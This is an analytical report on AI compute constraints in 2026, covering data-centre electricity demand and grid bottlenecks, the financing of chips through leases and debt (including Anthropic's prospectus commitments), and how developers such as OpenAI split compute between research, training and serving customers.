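The simplest remedy is to have the chips run pointless calculations while they wait. Suppose a 100-megawatt job would otherwise drop to half power for a fifth of the time. Filling those gaps raises its average draw from 90 to 100 megawatts, so it uses 11% more electricity. Since electricity is about 5% of what a new chip costs its owner, the job becomes about half a percent more expensive. Less wasteful methods need extra hardware. Nvidia put energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks and says this lowers their peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. Batteries can cover longer swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them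 by 2030.

So the swings have known and fairly cheap engineering solutions. But the swings still make it harder to run a site on its own generators, because there is no large grid to absorb what the batteries don't.

### How much electricity data centres will need

Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026 the IEA projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. By November its projection was roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which models policies governments have adopted or announced.

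AI-focused data centres account for two thirds of the projected growth in data centres' electricity use. According to Enlit, an energy-industry publisher, the IEA projected in April that they would use 465 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025 and an increase of about 310 TWh.

Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, which is slow by the standards of the chip market. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025 alone. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, designers will sell about 33 million H100e that year. At the efficiency of a GB200, these chips would need 27 gigawatts of IT power. With another 30% for cooling and losses and an average load of 70%, they would use around 220 TWh a year once installed, about 70% of the growth that the IEA expects over five years.

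The comparison is inexact because the 33 million is an extrapolation, some new chips replace old ones, and others go into buildings that the IEA may not count as AI-focused. Even so, the two figures are hard to reconcile. Unless chip sales slow sharply, either electricity use will exceed the IEA's central projection well before 2030 or a large number of chips will lack the power to run.

The IEA chose the lower path deliberately. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a set of IEA slides from June 2026, explains that the agency's outlook to 2030 has stayed close to its 2025 outlook because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains hold back growth. The IEA sees more room for growth to exceed its outlook after 2030. Its satellite tracking already points to faster growth. The capacity of what it calls AI factories, advanced data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in the 18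 months before April 2026.

### Why new power takes so long

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA names delayed grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits on growth. A shortage of memory or packaging reduces the number of finished accelerators and so the power needed, while a shortage of grid connections or transformers leaves finished accelerators waiting for power. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, takes the outlook to mean that the real bottleneck is grids, not chips. Lead times support that reading, at least for the longer run. The newsletter currentclimatedp, in *The IEA Weighs in*, gives them as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Memory also matters in the nearer term, since the IEA expects that shortage to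 last at least until the end of 2027.

New projects are also very large. Morales reports that 93 planned or existing AI factories have a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, an average of more than 500 megawatts each. According to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), 50 gigawatts is roughly Britain's peak demand, and planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than the whole region now uses at its peak.

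Some of these will probably never be built, because a developer that is unsure where it will get power first has reason to apply in several places. Grid companies cannot easily tell serious applications from speculative ones. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in connection queues worldwide, but that total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres and other large users. It is a better indication of how slowly grid companies process requests than of how much power AI needs.

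Grid companies and regulators have begun to reduce the number of projects waiting for a grid connection. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviews the main methods. Some places require a project to reach a minimum stage of planning before it can join the queue. Others demand money up front, give priority to projects that bring their own generation, or assess many applications together. Texas assesses applications together, but BloombergNEF has not yet seen evidence that this helps.

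### Gas turbines, batteries and remote sites

Developers who cannot wait can generate their own power. SpaceXAI got Colossus 1 running in 2024 with the help of mobile gas turbines beside the building, and many others have since announced similar plans. Currentclimatedp puts the on-site generation proposed for data centres at 70 gigawatts, nearly all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 gigawatts were under construction. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

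A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, because some will always be under repair and the rest must handle swings in demand. The IEA estimates that such sites have to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than their demand. A site that uses a gigawatt for IT and another quarter of a gigawatt for cooling would therefore need 1.6 to 2.1 gigawatts of generators. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, they would cost $4 billion to $5.3 billion. A site of that size full of B300s would earn that much in five or six weeks at the rents of late November 2026, before other costs.

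For on-site gas power, turbine delivery is a bigger obstacle than price. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* reports that the most advanced models are sold out years ahead. Only a few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades and coatings. Manufacturers are wary of building new factories for a boom that might end, so for now they are mostly expanding existing ones. The IEA doubts that on-site gas will get data centres running sooner on a large scale, though it probably will for the companies first in line for turbines. BloombergNEF warns that plants built as a stopgap may keep running long after the grid connection arrives because they are already paid for.

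Batteries can keep a site running for a few hours when the grid is short of power, which makes a grid company more willing to connect it, but they can't replace a power station.

Developers can also build where there is spare power. Remote sites are better suited to research than to serving customers, because a few extra hundredths of a second of delay matters little for a training run. Small experiments and evaluations can run almost anywhere, but a large training run needs a great deal of power at one site. Some governments encourage building where power is available. BloombergNEF describes special economic zones that speed up permits for projects near spare grid capacity.

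### Cutting load for a few hours a year

Grid companies size their systems for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, typically on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to use less power at peak times can connect without waiting for new lines and power stations. This is called a non-firm or flexible connection. The IEA estimates that such connections, along with technology that gets more out of existing lines, could admit up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect to grids worldwide.

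The best-known study of the idea is *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 organisations that balance supply and demand in their own parts of the United States and together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They assumed that each region's grid could supply its highest past summer peak at any time in summer, and its highest past winter peak at any time in winter. They added a constant new load to every hour and, whenever the total exceeded the seasonal peak, cut the new load by the excess. They increased the size of the new load until these cuts reached a chosen share of the energy it would otherwise have used in a year.

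| Share of yearly energy given up | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, and on average they remove about a quarter of the new load.

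These numbers are an upper limit. The study leaves out transmission bottlenecks within each region, but a site behind an overloaded substation can't use spare capacity elsewhere. It also treats power stations as available whenever demand is below the peak, though many shut down for maintenance in spring and autumn. The 76 gigawatts is a one-time gain that all new users have to share. Even half of it would be far more than the roughly 18 gigawatts that all the world's AI-focused data centres drew on average in 2025.

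A gigawatt site full of B300s earns about $125 million a day at late-November rents, so losing 22 hours of that income a year to the cuts would cost a developer about $114 million. If a flexible connection lets the site open one day earlier, the extra day's income covers the first year of cuts.

The cost depends heavily on which jobs stop. Cuts totaling 85 hours a year and averaging 1.7 hours each would mean about 50 cuts. If a single training job filled the site and stopped completely each time, it would lose those 85 hours plus perhaps an hour per restart, as in the Beam run, for a total of 135 hours worth about $700 million. An operator would lose much less by keeping that job running and stopping others. Evaluations and data generation can pause almost anywhere, and small trial runs can pause after saving a checkpoint. In reinforcement learning, some of the chips that generate attempts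 can drop out while the rest continue. Customers will not wait two hours for an answer, but the developer can send their requests to another region.

Slowing chips down is often better than stopping them. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in which software cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours of high demand, about the average cut in the Duke study. The software slowed or paused jobs that users had marked as flexible and protected the rest. No one has tested whether this works as smoothly with 100,000 chips, and a developer whose chips are all busy with one urgent job has less work it can delay. Developers also worry that a winter storm could bring a two-day cut, and few would sign a contract that didn't limit the hours.

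### Does power bind before chips do?

Lead times support the view that power will be the first limit. Chip designers have been raising their quarterly deliveries about 2.5-fold a year, and no electricity grid has ever grown nearly that fast. The opposing argument is that developers can outbid almost anyone for power because electricity is such a small part of their costs. BloombergNEF makes the same point, citing the "huge financial rewards" of getting a site powered quickly.

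There is good evidence that some chips sit unused until a powered building is ready for them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company was short of powered buildings to plug chips into, and no longer short of chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, with a combined capacity of almost 100 megawatts, might stand empty for years until the city's utility had upgraded its grid. That same month, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast of more than $5 billion by only about $150 million because an outside developer was late finishing a data centre. People often count construction delays like this one as power shortages, but more electricity would not have fixed it.

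A jump in memory prices in 2026 suggests that chips were at least as scarce as power for much of the year. If most new accelerators had been sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity, buyers would have had little reason to bid up the parts for more of them. People on both sides also cite the high chip rents of 2026, but a rented chip comes with power, so its price rises whichever of the two is scarce. Power could become the scarcer of the two as memory factories expand, because turbines and power lines take longer to add than memory production.

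Developers have paid to move up the queue for power, but outbidding a rival for a turbine mostly changes who gets the power and only slowly increases the total. This may be enough for the five largest developers for some years, because they use around half of the world's AI computing power, AI-focused sites as a whole use well under 1% of the world's electricity, and there are still many buyers they could outbid. Those buyers include households, though, which is a problem for the argument from cost.

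### Local opposition

People who live near a planned site worry about their electricity bills, water, noise and exhaust from gas turbines. The worry about bills is reasonable, but a new data centre doesn't always raise them. According to the IEA, a large, steady customer can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the fixed costs. Where the grid has little spare capacity, the utility has to invest to serve the new customer, which can raise prices. The effect on bills depends largely on whether regulators make the data centre pay for the lines and power stations built for it.

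Opponents of data centres have won several votes. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer went on with its plans for the same land, outside the city's jurisdiction, with a design that used less water. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total includes delayed projects that may still be built.

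By late 2026, local campaigns against data centres had grown into efforts to pause or ban construction. Developers still kept building. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, they planned to start $160 billion of US data-centre projects in the last quarter of the year, though some of these may not be completed. Local refusal is the only obstacle that developers can't overcome by paying more for power. So far, it has mostly affected where data centres are built and how long they take.

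## Whether the money can be found: company accounts, leases and debt

A developer can usually get chips and power sooner by paying more, if it can find the money. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for computing partly from revenue and partly with investors' money, and many of the companies that rent them chips borrow heavily. Anthropic, the only one of the two with a public prospectus, has enough cash to pay its bills for the next year. After that, its plans depend on revenue growing about threefold.

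### Who pays for a chip before a researcher uses it

A cloud company usually buys the chips and borrows part of the price. The lender wants evidence that the company can repay the loan, and the best evidence is a lease in which an AI developer promises to pay rent for several years. The cloud company repays the loan from this rent.

A cloud company might buy a B300 for $65,000, including its share of the server and network, and borrow 80% of the price, or $52,000, at 7% interest over four years. The repayments would come to about $1.71 per accelerator-hour, and electricity, space and upkeep would add 78 cents. If a customer leased the chip for four years at $4 an hour, the company would have $1.51 an hour left after these costs. Without a lease, repayment would depend on future rents. If those fell to $2 an hour, the company would be 49 cents an hour short of covering the repayments and running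 costs.

The lender can often seize the chips if the borrower stops paying, but used chips may not be worth enough to cover the debt. After two years, the cloud company in this example would still owe about $27,800, or 43% of the purchase price. Lenders protect themselves by lending a smaller share of the purchase price. For a one-gigawatt site with $31 billion of equipment, a cloud company needs $6.2 billion of its own money if lenders provide 80%, and $15.5 billion if they provide 50%. At 50%, a company with only $6.2 billion could buy 40% as many chips as it could at 80%.

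*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan that SpaceXAI agreed to in June 2025. If the company defaults, the lenders can take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 GPUs and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back. McNulty doubts that this protection is worth much, because a cluster's value depends on its condition and on the staff who know how to run it. About 9% of such GPUs fail each year, so a lender that seized the cluster would need people to repair it.

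Large deals often use a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own the chips and owe the debt. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. The vehicle would borrow the money, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. If the used chips turned out to be worth less than expected, Broadcom would cover some of the loss on the safer classes of debt. The debt would reportedly stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

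Such arrangements let a developer use many chips while buying very few. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

### How a lease turns research into a fixed bill

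A developer that leases accelerators pays the same rent however many experiments it runs, and nobody can know in advance how many a research programme will need. A three-year lease on 10,000 accelerators at $4 an hour each costs about $1.05 billion. If the researchers decide after a year that their approach has failed, the developer still owes about $700 million. Cancelling their experiments saves almost no cash, but it frees chips that the developer can give to another project, use to serve customers or perhaps sublet.

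The real cost of an experiment is therefore whatever else the developer could have done with the chips in that time. That cost is high when customers are waiting for capacity and close to zero when the chips would otherwise sit idle. A developer whose sales disappoint may even run more experiments for a while, because it has already promised to pay for the chips.

Fixed bills help a company whose sales are rising quickly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. The share fell because revenue grew 14-fold while the compute bill grew only about fourfold. If sales fell, the bill would take up a larger share of revenue, because most of it would stay the same.

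Developers also have to sign leases long before they know what they will earn. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it had too little capacity and might not be able to pay if it had too much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports Amodei saying that the company plans around a pessimistic scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

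### What the cloud companies spend and borrow

Four companies pay for much of the world's AI equipment. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The total, up to $740 billion, is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so 80% more money should buy roughly 2.3 times as much computing power. That is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales since 2024.

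The four companies and Oracle have also promised more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The count includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to how many chips the companies will buy.

Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in, and the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. They can borrow on good terms because they earn large profits from advertising, software and retail. But capital spending already takes up most of the leading companies' operating profits, so it can't keep growing by 70 or 80% a year for long unless AI revenue grows too.

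### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay

OpenAI's compute bill was about $16 billion in 2025, and the $50 billion that Brockman gave for 2026 was a plan.

Anthropic's costs are better documented because it filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October before its first public sale of shares. It added its third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from several reports on these filings. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

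| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | about 70 cents | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | loss of $0.6 billion |

These results are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Press accounts also disagree about computing costs in the first half. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a total compute bill of $8.9 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone. The lower figure fits the other accounts, and the higher one probably includes research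 costs other than computing.

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on capacity under short-term commitments. The company attributes its operating loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, which it did not pay in cash that quarter. It says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much, the same capacity on long contracts would have saved $2.5 billion and turned the operating loss into a $1.9 billion profit.

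Much of the short-term capacity probably came from SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that SpaceX's largest customer, which SpaceX does not name, paid $5.03 billion in the same quarter, or 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

If Anthropic spends at least as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its bill for 2026 will be at least $28.6 billion, more than four times the $6.8 billion it reportedly paid for cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's planned $50 billion brings the total to almost $79 billion. Recovering the four cloud companies' $740 billion over five years would take $148 billion a year, before interest and electricity. The comparison is crude, because some of the $740 billion goes to long-lasting buildings or has nothing to do with AI, and because the two developers also rent from other companies. Still,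 the cloud companies need a lot of income from other customers, from their own products or from future growth in rents.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

By 10 November 2026 Anthropic had purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

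Lower totals in the press come from earlier versions of the prospectus or leave out some leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), for example, gives $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments that even the higher totals leave out.

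The table lists four of the largest arrangements. Some may overlap, and the SpaceX and Amazon figures come from different dates and sources, so they can't simply be added together.

| Arrangement | Size | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases of chips in dedicated data centres |
| Google | about $121.3 billion | Commitment to buy cloud services |
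| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Amazon | over $100 billion across ten years | Up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips |

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's plan to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. The company expects this long-term capacity to replace its more expensive short-term rentals. Some power contracts last 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases, so Anthropic could still be paying for power long after it returns the chips.

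Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX was for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and could be worth up to $45 billion by May 2029, according to the website inter.capital. Later agreements raised the monthly payment to $3.1 billion from December 2026, or $37 billion a year. But Anthropic could leave the whole arrangement by the end of May 2027. If it gave notice as early as possible, it would pay at most about $19 billion from December 2026 onward, so most of the $120.5 billion is optional.

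Other commitments depend on whether suppliers can deliver. The filing of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion was for contracts that a party could terminate or that would start only if certain conditions were met. Some suppliers still needed financing, buildings or permits. The cloud company Nscale, for example, had promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of a contract with Lambda would end if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its building. Such conditions protect Anthropic from paying for capacity that never arrives, but they mean it can't count on that capacity for research.

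SpaceX can also give notice from early 2027, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027. Cape Fear Advisors see a risk that Anthropic could lose a large block of chips months before their replacements were ready if SpaceX ended the agreement early.

### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic can easily cover the coming year's commitments. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies. The total is about $264 billion, before fees and any cash it gained or lost in the meantime, which is 3.7 times the $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027.

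Anthropic has also spent little of the money it raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion, and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The large losses in the headlines, such as $23.3 billion in the third quarter, came mostly from an accounting charge for convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. The charge uses no cash and grows as the company becomes more valuable.

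Payments after 2027 will be harder to cover. After the first 12 months, another $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If compute continued to take 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need about $202 billion of revenue a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter. If it grew by the same amount every quarter, it would reach the required rate in the spring of 2028. Payments may well start lower and rise over the period, which would give Anthropic more time to increase its revenue.

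Anthropic needs to keep growing for several years to pay for what it has ordered, but its revenue does not need to keep doubling every few months. Its recent growth is encouraging. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and customers who were already buying a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can buy less or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver in June 2026, which is small compared with its own commitments. The company has begun to offer discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts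 would make its income more predictable but lower its margin.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Anthropic's suppliers are also among its investors and lenders. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Some of Amazon's money will therefore come back to it as revenue, an arrangement known as circular financing.

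Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, lends to Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to repay Broadcom later. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each year rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google could provide another $20 billion of financing and Amazon $15 billion.

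Manufacturers in many industries lend money to their customers, which isn't necessarily a problem. But a supplier can mistake demand it has financed for outside demand. If a developer's sales then disappoint, the supplier loses orders at the same time as its loans to the developer and shares in it lose value. SpaceX would be exposed even if it lent nothing, because one customer provides a third of its revenue.

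In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made stress in one area more likely to spread. It also found share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls. A fall in share prices would make it harder for developers to raise money by selling shares, just when lenders were also becoming more careful.

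Anthropic's share sale gives some idea of how much money comes from outside the circle. The seven buyers in the private sale, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all make chips, supply parts for them or rent them out. They provided 22% of the $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised that month, and the other 78% came from the public sale. So Anthropic does not depend mainly on its suppliers for cash. But outside investors can also be wrong about future revenue, and their investment does not resolve the Bank of England's doubts about share prices.

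### Who can still borrow

Smaller cloud companies have more trouble borrowing than Amazon or Microsoft. Their only business is renting out chips, so if rents fall they have no other income to repay their loans. In October 2026 Nebius took a loan of just under a year from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was nearly closed, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A loan that short comes due before the chips have earned back their price, so the company has to borrow again. The US Federal Reserve had also recently raised interest rates, while investors were growing more sceptical of this kind of borrowing, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*

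Elon Musk went further in late October, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Musk is not neutral, since SpaceX competes with these companies and had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs. But the 15 to 16% interest that buyers want on CoreWeave's newest bonds also suggests that borrowing has become harder, though money is still available at high rates.

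Interest at 15% instead of 7% would add only 27 cents an hour to the repayments in the B300 example. The bigger risk for cloud companies is that lenders will advance a smaller share of the price or refuse to lend without a lease from a creditworthy tenant.

Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects many of the smaller companies to fail because their GPUs lose value faster than they repay their loans. Feeley thinks creditors would recover most of their money from powered sites and grid connections, which richer companies would buy cheaply. The fall in H100 rents between 2023 and October 2025 supports this view, but the rise in 2026 shows how much it depends on timing. A company with a four-year lease from a reliable tenant can survive a fall in rents that would ruin one that rents out its GPUs by the month.

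Chip suppliers are trying to keep funding available. In August 2026 Nvidia announced agreements in principle with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). The sum is large even compared with the four cloud companies' $740 billion, but agreements in principle are not yet loans. If Nvidia bears some of the risk, it will also depend more on how well its customers do.

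### How long developers can outgrow the chip supply

In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated how long OpenAI and Anthropic could go on growing faster than the supply of chips. Suppose the two together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

They would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 80%. They would reach 100% after 5.6 years, and from then on could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

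Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the limit would probably come sooner. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and need much of it. If the two developers could get only the other two thirds, they would reach the limit in a little over four years. The world total is also growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. If it reaches 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, it will have grown about 2.65-fold that year, and at that rate the two developers' share would double in 1.7 years instead of 2.4. The five largest developers already use a little under half of the operating chips. If all five quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would be using all of it in about three years.

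Once developers reach the limit, fourfold growth requires chip production to grow fourfold each year. Chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to be about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. Borrowing could not plausibly pay for that unless AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster.

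Research would continue if growth slowed. A company that spends the same amount each year still adds chips, and newer chips do more computation for the same money. Developers can also find better methods with the computing power they already have. But if a developer's computing power doubled each year instead of quadrupling, after two years it could run only a quarter as much computation.

### What a credit squeeze would do to research

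A financial crisis would reduce orders for new chips much more than the use of chips already running. A B300 is worth running at any rent above the 78 cents an hour it costs to keep on, even if its owner has gone bankrupt and a lender has taken it over. Orders for new chips would fall first, and developers would notice some months later, when the capacity they had expected didn't arrive.

Lower rents would help developers that still had cash, but only on contracts they could renegotiate or leave, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX. A developer with less cash would have to sublet its chips for whatever it could get or use them to serve paying customers, leaving fewer for research.

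## How developers divide compute between experiments, final training and customers

In 2024 OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and the rest on running models for customers. In 2025 it spent roughly equal amounts on each. Only about a tenth of the 2024 research spending went to the training runs that produced released models. The few other developers with usable figures also spent most of their research compute on work other than such runs.

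### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and that OpenAI had therefore bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two, for a total of $5 billion.

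To estimate how much of this went to final training runs, Epoch AI priced the models that OpenAI released or announced from the spring of 2024 to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. The geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives a cost of about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all the models together, so the one-tenth figure depends heavily on this one model. Under these assumptions, GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, and the upper figure is almost a quarter of the research budget.

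The remaining $4.5 billion covered experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI trained but never released. There is no public breakdown of spending among these.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Final training runs (part of research) | about $0.5 billion | not known |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | $8 billion to $8.8 billion |
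| Research share of the total | 74% | about 50% |

The 2025 research figure comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). They calculated the higher inference figure from OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33% on $13.1 billion of revenue. The lower figure, just over $8 billion, was reported by The Information. Research compute grew by about two thirds in a year, while inference compute grew more than fourfold. Between 40% and 50% of inference in 2025 served free ChatGPT users.

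OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest a larger share for research. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion for the direct costs of serving customers. If all $17.2 billion paid for computing, research took a little over 60% of it. OpenAI also rented chips from other cloud companies and may have used a larger share of those for customers, so an even split across the whole company is still possible. TechSpot gives company-wide totals of $19.2 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, but the research and development total includes salaries and other non-compute costs.

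These figures exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. By Epoch AI's high estimate, those chips would equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and counting them would lower research's share from 50% to about 40%.

Anthropic also spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. Downing reported from the company's prospectus that most of its compute still goes to research. We can't check this against the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, because that figure covers more than serving customers, as Sacra points out.

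### Turning FLOP into dollars

OpenAI in 2024 might have been a special case, so Denain and Wu compared it with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much arithmetic each final training run took. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each run by dividing its arithmetic by the amount one chip performs in an hour (its peak hourly rate times MFU), then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip.

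Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an MFU of 25% performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs 22.5 million accelerator-hours. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $45 million.

The estimated cost depends heavily on MFU and the hourly price of compute, which companies rarely publish. Denain and Wu use an MFU range of 15 to 35% for ordinary training and a price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With those ranges, the run in the example could cost from $24 million to $112 million.

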